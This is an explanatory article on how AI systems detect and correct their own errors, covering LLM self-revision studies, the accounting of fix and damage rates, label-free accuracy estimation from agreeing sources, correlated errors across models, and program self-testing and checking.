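# How AI systems detect their own errors, and how far self-correction can raise their abilities

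## What finding and fixing one's own mistakes involves

Self-correction in artificial intelligence is a procedure in which a system checks its own output for mistakes and fixes them. Most current work on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers study it partly because these models make errors in fluent, confident prose and write far more than people can check. A more ambitious goal is self-improvement, since a system that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones could repeatedly learn from the difference without anyone marking its work.

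In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer in the first place. The model and the question are the same on both attempts, and the model has received no new information in between.

### How a language model answers and learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until a token comes up that marks the end. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

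p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's answer is one random draw from many possible ones. If the model solves a given problem on 70% of draws, a user who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a failure. Engineers can remove the randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token, but a likely opening can still lead to a bad solution. The model also produces the early steps before it has worked out the later ones. On a second pass, its input includes the complete attempt, so the computation differs from the first.

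Huang and colleagues doubt that revision helps, because a well-trained model with a good prompt should already be giving its best answer, and asking it to review that answer may only push it towards a different one. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, arguing that a model gains no information about the truth by rereading its own answer. They gave people and five language models the same two-pass task on multiple-choice mathematics. The people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. But a second pass can help without new information, as it did for the people in this study. A multiplication problem, for example, already contains everything needed to solve it. The solver lacks computation, and a second pass supplies more of it.

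There is also some evidence that models can correct more of their own errors than they usually do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors from outside. The "blind spot", meaning errors in its own work that a model had the knowledge to catch but missed, averaged 64.5%. Adding a word such as "However" after the mistake prompted some corrections.

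A model's knowledge comes from training. Developers first run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights in small steps so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score often comes from a label, which is a correct answer or a right/wrong mark supplied from outside the system. Labels cost money, and nobody has them for unsolved problems, so a model's own judgments would be a valuable substitute.

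A model acts as a generator when it produces answers. A verifier is whatever judges an answer right or wrong. It can be the same model, another model, a suite of software tests, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. When a model judges its own answers, researchers call this self-verification.

### Four abilities

Correcting a mistake involves four abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, repairing it, and knowing when to leave an answer alone. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another.

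A model that recognises more of its errors does not necessarily fix more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but fixed only 27% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%. A model can fix more errors than it recognises because it can reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without noticing that its first attempt was wrong.

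Locating the error matters because the model has to restart from a correct step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected step-by-step solutions with the first mistaken step marked. The best model they tested, GPT-4, identified that step (or the absence of any mistake) only 53% of the time, on tasks as simple as sorting words alphabetically. They then told another model, PaLM 2, where its own first mistake was and had it redo the solution from there. It fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they pointed it to a random step.

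*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models that search for their own errors. They were 2.7 times as likely to make a successful correction when they restarted from before the first mistake as when they restarted from after it. Poor information about an error's location can be worse than none. In Li's tests, GPT-3.5's fix rate fell from 27% to 15% when it was given its own guess about where the error was. Good information does not always help much, though. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), models corrected 16.9% of cases when told only that their answer was wrong, and 19.9% when also given hints about the suspect passage.

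A model may also fail to fix a detected error because it doesn't know the correct answer. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, checked models' claims about chemical compounds against reference databases. When the database flagged an error and supplied the true value, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged claims. The researchers then added a second detector, which flagged a claim when repeated samples from the model disagreed. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the share of errors caught rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector also flagged many correct values, and it didn't supply the true value, so the models often replaced one wrong number with another.

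Leaving right answers alone is the easiest of the four abilities to overlook, but Huang and colleagues call it the key to self-correction. It conflicts with the others. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried different instructions on one small model, Llama3-8B, and averaged the results over three tests. When they just asked the question again, the model kept 91% of its right answers and fixed 29% of its wrong ones. When they told it to look for faults, it kept only 68% and fixed 49%. When they told it to trust itself, it kept 96% and fixed 15%. Changing the instructions improved one ability at the expense of the other, without making the model better at telling which answers were wrong.

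### Whose feedback, and what it changes

Internal feedback on a model's answer comes from the model itself, for example as a written critique or a stated confidence level. External feedback comes from outside the model, for example from a person's comment, another model's opinion, a database entry or the result of running a program. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right.

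Experiments can easily blur the line between correcting errors with outside information and correcting them without it. Some early studies used the true labels to stop revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that the gains disappeared when the labels were removed. Polat and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the task fixed. On formation energies, checking against a database cut the error rate from 31% to 24%, while self-critique without tools raised it to 38% because it fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

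Correcting one answer is also different from improving the model. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, define self-correction as revision during inference, while the model is in use. Such a revision doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as likely to make a mistake the next time someone asks the same question. To improve the model, someone has to train it on what the checking found. A user needs a good answer, so a flagged answer has to be fixed, but a training procedure can discard flagged answers and use the rest, so detecting mistakes may be enough.

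### The accounting of one revision

Let a be the model's initial accuracy. The fix rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after one revision is then

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r.

The first term counts the right answers that stay right after revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision corrects. Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity, which holds exactly for any set of questions marked before and after revision.

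If the system revises only the answers that its verifier flags, each rate is the product of two others. The fix rate is the share of errors flagged times the share of those repaired. The damage rate is the false-alarm rate (how often the verifier flags a right answer) times the share of falsely flagged answers that revision makes wrong. Polat and colleagues tested this version on molecular formulas, where 22% of the models' answers were wrong. The database check flagged 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those, which predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%. The observed rate was 4%.

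Suppose a verifier detects 60% of errors and the model corrects half of those. The verifier also wrongly flags 10% of right answers, and the model changes 80% of those to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers corrected is then r = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the share of right answers made wrong is d = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model starts at 50% accuracy, revision raises it to 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.61, a gain of 11 points. If it starts at 90%, revision lowers it to 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.858, a loss of 4.2 points.

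Out of 1,000 answers, the weaker model gets 500 wrong. The verifier flags 300 of these and 50 of the right answers, so most of its flags are correct. The stronger model gets only 100 wrong, and the verifier flags 60 of these and 90 of the right answers. The verifier still flags the same share of wrong answers and the same share of right ones, but most of its flags are now on right answers. Revision then fixes 30 answers but spoils 72.

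### Why a better model needs a more exact verifier

Revision helps only if r is greater than d × a/(1 − a). Reitich points out that the multiplier a/(1 − a) grows quickly with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%, means that revision lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. The table gives the false-alarm rate above which revision does harm, with the example's other rates unchanged.

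| Accuracy before | Accuracy after, with 10% false alarms | Highest harmless false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 76.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 88.9% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 91.4% | 0.4% |

Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) put 29 openly available models through one round of revision. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on a set of yes/no reading questions each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The small model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the large model. But the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the large model's fell by 1.1, because the small model started at 17% accuracy and the large one at 89%, so the small model had far more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to lose.

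The small model's gain may be overstated. Its starting score was 17%, but Yang and colleagues measured 71% on GSM8K for an earlier Llama of the same size, so the low score is probably due in part to answers that the marking software could not read. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) show in *The Calibration Floor* how this can inflate a gain. An unreadable first answer is marked wrong, and if the second is readable and correct, it counts as a correction even though the reasoning may not have changed. They found that where unreadable answers were common, these formatting effects outweighed real changes of answer. The identity still holds in these cases, but r and d then include changes in formatting as well as real changes of answer.

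A strong model can still gain from revision if it rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report that Gemini 3 Pro began at 81% accuracy on open-ended reasoning problems and gained 1.4 points by revising its answers. It fixed about 9% of its errors and spoiled only about one right answer in 200. Because a highly accurate model has many more right answers to spoil than errors to fix, it needs a verifier that rarely flags correct work.

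The same arithmetic applies to repeated revision. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that accuracy settles at r/(r + d) if the two rates stay constant. In the example, that is 0.30/0.38, or about 79%, whether the model starts at 50% or 90%. But the rates can change. Samanta and colleagues found that over successive rounds their models flagged more of the wrong answers but became much worse at recognising the right ones still in the loop. Training could also change the rates, perhaps for the better. How far self-correction can go therefore depends on where a system can get a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones when nobody supplies the labels, and on what it can achieve by using that signal repeatedly.

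## Detecting errors by comparing independent answers

One way to detect errors without labels is to put the same questions to several sources and compare their answers. If two sources disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have perfect scores, but two who agree on every answer could have any score.

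Suppose two models answer 100 yes/no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those 30. On the other 70, both are right or both are wrong, so their average accuracy could be anything from 15% to 85%. Corrada-Emmanuel uses limits of this kind to build alarms that go off when at least one AI judge must have fallen below a required grade. Narrowing the range further requires assumptions about how the models make mistakes.

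### Three sources and no labels

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, credit Dawid and Skene with perhaps the first attempt at this problem, in 1979. The Dawid–Skene method starts with a guess at the right answers, often the majority vote. It estimates each source's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to weight the sources' answers and make a better guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, introduced a more direct method based on how pairs of sources agree.

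The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, the chance that one source is wrong does not depend on whether another is. The simplest version also assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common as true answers, and that each source is equally accurate whichever is true.

We can code each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, so that the product of two sources' answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) and disagree with probability a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂. The average product is the first probability minus the second, which simplifies to (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1). If we define b as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a perfect source has b = 1 and a coin-flipper has b = 0, the average product is b₁b₂.

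Take three sources with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so that their b values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An observer who knows none of these numbers can still count how often each pair agrees, which is 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. The average products are

b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels b₂ and b₃:

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So b₁ is 0.8 and source 1 is 90% accurate. Dividing the other products by 0.8 gives b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4.

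The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Sources with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as these three, because two sources that are usually wrong on yes/no questions also usually match. The answers alone can't show which set of accuracies is correct, so Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the sources do better than chance.

Two sources would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90% and 80% or from 98% and 75%. For medical tests, epidemiologists solve this problem with the Hui–Walter method, which applies two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns and six independent measurements. This method also needs conditional independence. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024)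 adapts it to machine learning.

Estimates made without labels are less precise. With 1,000 questions, the estimate for source 1 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if someone graded the same answers.

Parisi and colleagues also handle cases where the true answers are not evenly split between yes and no. They use the covariance of two sources' answers, which measures how much the answers vary together beyond what their averages would produce. This covariance equals the product of the two sources' b values and a factor that is the same for every pair, where b is now based on the average of a source's accuracy on true yeses and its accuracy on true noes. The covariances are therefore enough to rank the sources. Jaffe and colleagues recover the shared factor from how triples of sources vary together, which gives each source's accuracy on yeses and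 noes separately.

There is some evidence that such estimates are useful on real data. In *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, Jung and Lease (2012) compared label-free performance estimates for ten classifiers from a competition with scores based on expert judgments. The two correlated strongly on three of four performance measures. A cruder method, which for each item treated a randomly chosen classifier's answer as the truth, typically did as well as Dawid and Skene's.

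### From accuracies to individual errors

Given the accuracies, we can use the same assumptions to calculate the chance that a particular answer is right. The possibilities for source 1 in the example are as follows.

| Other sources' answers | Share of questions | Chance that source 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with source 1 | 51% | 98.8% |
| Only source 3 disagrees | 23% | 93.9% |
| Only source 2 disagrees | 15% | 84.0% |
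| Both disagree with source 1 | 11% | 49.1% |

Flagging the questions on which both other sources disagree with source 1 would catch 56% of source 1's errors and would also flag 6% of its right answers. This is useful for detecting errors, but switching to the majority's answer raises accuracy only from 90% to 90.2%, because source 1 is right on almost half of the flagged questions.

### When the sources share their mistakes

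Three copies of the same model always agree, so every average product is 1 and the calculation rates each copy as 100% accurate, whatever its true accuracy. The calculation can also mislead when only two sources are identical. If those two are 70% accurate and a third, independent source is 90% accurate, the average product is 1 for the identical pair and 0.32 for each of the other two pairs. The calculation then rates the identical sources at 100% and the independent one at 66%.

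With more than three sources, such copying can be detectable. Parisi and colleagues analysed a "cartel", a group of sources that aims at some target other than the truth. If the other sources are honest, no single set of b values can produce the resulting covariances. But if every source belongs to the cartel, a single set of b values fits again. The method then measures how closely each source follows the cartel's target and cannot detect that this target is not the truth.

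The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced a well-known case with the same structure in 2000, which Melchior (2020) describes in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*. Roxanne's gas gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then compares the reading with her belief and concludes that the gauge was accurate this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But a gauge stuck on "full" would have given her the same perfect record. An observation supports the gauge's reliability only if it is more likely with a working gauge than with a broken one. Roxanne's belief about the tank would match the reading in either case, so repeating the check adds no evidence.

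In practice, Roxanne needs a second way of finding out how much fuel she has, such as a dipstick, that would not fail whenever the gauge does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains the problem with requiring her to know first that the gauge is reliable. If every source had to meet that requirement before it could give us knowledge, we might never be able to gain any.

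### Training models to disagree with a model's errors

Engineers can also train extra models specifically to provide answers for comparison. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, did this for image and review classifiers used on data unlike their training data, such as wildlife photographs with a different mix of species.

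In one version, the procedure trains five check models on the original labelled data, each from a different random starting point. When most of them disagree with the main model on a new photograph, the procedure flags the photograph as a likely error and uses the check models' majority answer as its pseudo-label. The check models then train a little more on the labelled data and, with a tenth of the weight, on the pseudo-labelled photographs, and the flagging starts afresh. Correct pseudo-labels make the check models more accurate, so they can find errors they initially shared with the main model. After five rounds, the procedure estimates the main model's accuracy as the share of photographs without a flag.

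The procedure has a mathematical guarantee if three conditions hold. The check models must rarely be wrong where the main model is right. They must keep disagreeing with it on photographs already flagged. On the main model's remaining errors, they must either be right or disagree with one another. Check models can expose an error even when they are wrong, because if five of them give five different wrong answers, at least four differ from the main model's answer. The method does not require all errors to be independent, but it fails when the check models make the same error as the main model.

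Chen, Liu and colleagues tested two versions on 59 pairs of training and test sets. On the wildlife photographs, the version described above misjudged a standard network's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. The best earlier method was off by 11.9 points, and using the network's own average confidence as the estimate was off by 38.8. Finding the individual errors was harder. On Amazon reviews, the other version misjudged accuracy by only 1.8 points, but its F1 score was 0.43. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The accuracy estimate can be nearly right even when many flags are wrong, because false alarms and missed errors cancel out. The method reduces the need to label new data, but the check models still depend on labelled training data.

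### Repeated samples from one language model

The easiest way to check a language model's answer is to sample the same model again and compare the answers. Self-consistency, a common method, samples many answers to a question and returns the most frequent one. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, uses disagreement among samples as a sign that the model has made something up. Developers also use the most frequent answer as a training signal.

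Both methods work well on unstable errors. If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples and its wrong answers scatter, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. But if it gives the same wrong answer in 95% of samples, there is a 46% chance that 15 more samples will all repeat it, and a vote will almost never correct it.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness. They drew 15 samples for every question that a model got wrong in two sets of trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, and unstable otherwise. They then tested a detector that measures how widely the meanings of a model's samples vary. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, the detector gave an unstable error a higher error score than a right answer 88% of the time.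 For self-consistent errors the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but no less accurate. When it reasoned step by step, its error rate at that level of agreement was 28%. These error rates may not hold for newer models. In every comparison, agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics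 than on the four-option questions. The mathematics answers range from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more.

Samples can pass a test of independence and still share errors. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026), researchers ran eight classifiers built on language models 100 times on each of 20 prompts. On any one prompt, the classifiers' answers were nearly independent of each other. Only one of the 20 prompts failed the test, as chance would predict. Across prompts, though, their answers were correlated, because some prompts are harder than others for all of them. The three-source calculation requires independence given the true answer, a stronger condition than independence given the prompt. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of yes/no questions and always wrong on the rest. Three samples from it would pass the single-prompt test every time, and the calculation would estimate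 its accuracy at 100%.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies should help if those models fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models shared more errors, based on 130 models, each compared only with models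 of similar performance from other developers.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and the models had few options to choose from. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those that the second model got right. Their figure is more useful for someone who wants to catch one model's errors, and it suggests that a stronger model from another family can catch many of them.

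Results for whole panels are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlated errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once, but this affects human forecasters too.

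Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models.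 People disagree about many of the test items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, but it means that any method that picks one of the models' answers can get at most about 95% of the 330 right.

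Some of these shared failures are disagreements with the answer key. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 science problems. The researchers set two aside and traced the other four to shared conventions or rules of thumb. In one, the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ/mol, while the official answer was the same quantity per gram. A chemist might not call that an error. When the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will also seem to share a mistake.

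Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much diversity can help. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A more accurate checker can be a better choice than one that differs more from the model it checks. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this shared error rate to 8.2%, while lowering each model's own error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw this trade-off in 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families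 lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula requires labels, because p₁, p₂ and ρ all depend on which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this cannot be determined from the answers alone when the models' errors are consistent. For example, two models might both accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject "61 is smaller than 72". Their verdicts have the same form as those of two models that are right about a different pair of numbers. A checker has to use something about the numbers themselves to tell the cases apart.

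## Detecting errors from the structure of a problem

A calculator can show that "61 is larger than 72" is false without consulting another source. Some problems allow more general checks because their answers must fit the question, or each other, in ways someone can test without knowing the right answer.

### Programs that check other programs

Blum and Kannan (1995) applied this idea to ordinary software in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A checker judges another program's output on one input at a time. According to UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, the checker must always accept the output of a program that is correct on every input, and it must reject a wrong output with very high probability.

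*Fingerprints, Polynomials, and Pattern Matching* (Sinclair, 2003) describes a checker for matrix multiplication that Freivalds invented. When a program claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two results are always equal. If C has a wrong entry in row i and column j, then once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of the j-th number makes the results match in row i. A checker that draws each number from 1,000 possible values therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a wrong product. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, and the check takes three million.

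Sorting can also be checked. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* explains that the checker has to confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, because a program could output an ordered list of the wrong numbers. To compare the two lists, the checker can multiply together (x − a) for every number a in the input, do the same for the output, and see whether the two products match at random values of x.

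A checker could also solve the problem again with a second program, at the risk of repeating the first one's errors. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) warns that two programs written for the same task may well contain the same mistake, which is also the problem with comparing similar language models. The theory therefore requires a tester to run faster than any correct program for the task, not counting its calls to the program under test, so that it can't work out the answer in the usual way.

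### Testing and repairing a linear function

Freivalds's check can reveal a wrong product, but it doesn't supply the right one. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to test and repair a program for certain functions by running it on other inputs. The simplest case is a linear function, where f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y.

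Let f(x) be the last two digits of 7x, for inputs from 0 to 99. Sums and differences also wrap around at 100. Suppose a program P is wrong on five of the 100 inputs, including 40. To find f(40), a user picks a random number r and computes P(40 + r) − P(r). If r is 23, the program returns 41 for input 63 and 61 for input 23. The difference, −20, wraps around to 80, which is correct because 7 × 40 = 280.

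The random number r is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, and so is x + r. P therefore has a 5% chance of being wrong on each, and at most a 10% chance of being wrong on at least one. If the user repeats this 11 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be wrong at most about 0.03% of the time.

Running P 11 times on the input 40 would give the same wrong answer each time. The repair works because it replaces the hard input with random ones, on which the program is usually right. Comparing several sources requires assuming that their errors are independent. The repair doesn't need that assumption, because the user chooses a new r each time, which makes the errors independent regardless of which inputs the program gets wrong.

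The user still needs to know that P is right on most inputs. To test this, the user picks random pairs x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* proves that if the test fails for a share δ of all pairs, and δ is below 1/16, then P agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − 2δ of inputs. A failure rate of 2.5% therefore guarantees at least 95% agreement. If the true failure rate were 2.5% or more, P would pass 200 random tests in a row less than 1% of the time.

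The guarantee no longer holds at higher failure rates. In an example by Coppersmith, a program returns 0, 1 or −1 when its input leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 after division by 3. It passes seven-ninths of the tests, but the closest linear function differs from it on two-thirds of inputs.

A program can also be linear and still wrong. If P computed 8x instead of 7x, it would pass every linearity test. Warmbrand describes a second test that catches this error by comparing the outputs for neighbouring inputs. Here, P(z + 1) should be 7 more than P(z). To run this test, someone has to know that f(1) = 7, which amounts to one label. The information about what is true comes from the person who knows this value and that the function is linear.

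### Why most questions lack this structure

The repair depends on random self-reducibility, which means f(x) can be recovered from the values of f at random inputs. In *Learning Randomized Reductions*, Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) note that many polynomials have this property if the arithmetic wraps around at a suitable number. Recovering f(x) for a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 random inputs.

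The more random inputs a function needs for self-correction, the more accurate the program must be. Warmbrand's method for multiplying two numbers splits each into two random parts and adds the four products of those parts. If the program is wrong on one input in 16, each try is right at least 75% of the time. With ten random inputs, the program's error rate must be below 5% to guarantee that most tries are right. So this kind of self-correction can make a mostly reliable program almost perfect, but it can't fix one that usually fails.

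For more than 40 years, experts had to find these reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built a system that runs a program on related random inputs and searches for equations connecting the outputs. In tests on 80 mathematical functions, it found reductions for 43 when it could combine inputs only in a few standard ways, and for 64 when a language model suggested other ways to combine them. One was the first known reduction for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks.

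Such a reduction makes the hardest input about as easy as a typical one, but most questions people ask language models don't have one. If someone asks who designed an obscure bridge, there is no known rule for working out the name from the answers to random other questions, even if the model answers all of those correctly. Rewording the question doesn't help much either, because a model that doesn't know the designer is likely to fail on every version.

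### Contradictions as evidence of error

Factual answers often have a looser structure, because some of them can't be true together. If one classifier labels a phrase as the name of a city and another labels it as the name of an animal, at least one of them is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

Contradictions put a lower limit on the number of errors. Suppose the two classifiers each judge 1,000 phrases and both say "yes" to 80 of them. At least 80 of the 2,000 answers must be wrong, an error rate of at least 4%. The true rate could be much higher, because errors don't always produce contradictions. If the classifiers label "Paris" as an animal and not as a city, both answers are wrong but consistent.

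In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used contradictions in classifiers' outputs to estimate the classifiers' accuracy without labeled data. They took 553,940 noun phrases from the Never-Ending Language Learning project, where six classifiers judged whether each phrase belonged to categories such as bird, lake and country. Some of their rules make two categories mutually exclusive, and others make one category a subset of another, so that every cat must also be an animal.

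The method combines these rules with agreement between classifiers to work out which answer is wrong. It treats the true categories and the classifiers' error rates as unknowns and looks for the values that break the rules as little as possible. If five classifiers label a phrase as a city and one labels it as an animal, the method will usually conclude that the animal label is wrong.

The rules can also help distinguish sources that are usually right from those that are usually wrong, which agreement alone can't do. For example, if all the classifiers' answers about seven mutually exclusive categories were reversed, a typical bird would be labeled a fish, a mammal, a city, a country, a lake and a river at once. The reversed answers can't be the correct ones, because nothing can belong to more than one of these categories.

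With seven mutually exclusive categories, Platanios and colleagues' estimates of six classifiers' error rates were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the best earlier method. With 11 categories and both kinds of rule, the averages were about 3 and 4.9 points. Their method also beat the earlier ones on data without logical rules, though by smaller margins, so the rules probably account for only part of the improvement.

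The method was much less successful at working out the individual answers. It scored 0.51 with seven categories and 0.62 with 11, on a measure that combines the share of a category's true members a method finds with the share of its choices that are right. A perfect score is 1, and the best earlier scores were 0.45 and 0.48.

A system can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If all the classifiers called every lake a river and every river a lake, they would never break the rule that nothing can be both. The system needs some information about the world to rule out a set of beliefs that is consistent but false.

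### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector with unlimited examples and computing time could learn to recognize a language model's false statements from true statements alone.

In their model, a possible world is the set of statements true in it, which the theory calls a "language". The detector has a numbered list of possible worlds. The list may be infinite, and one of the worlds on it is the real world, K. The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in any given world on the list, and whether the statement belongs to G, the set of everything the language model can output.
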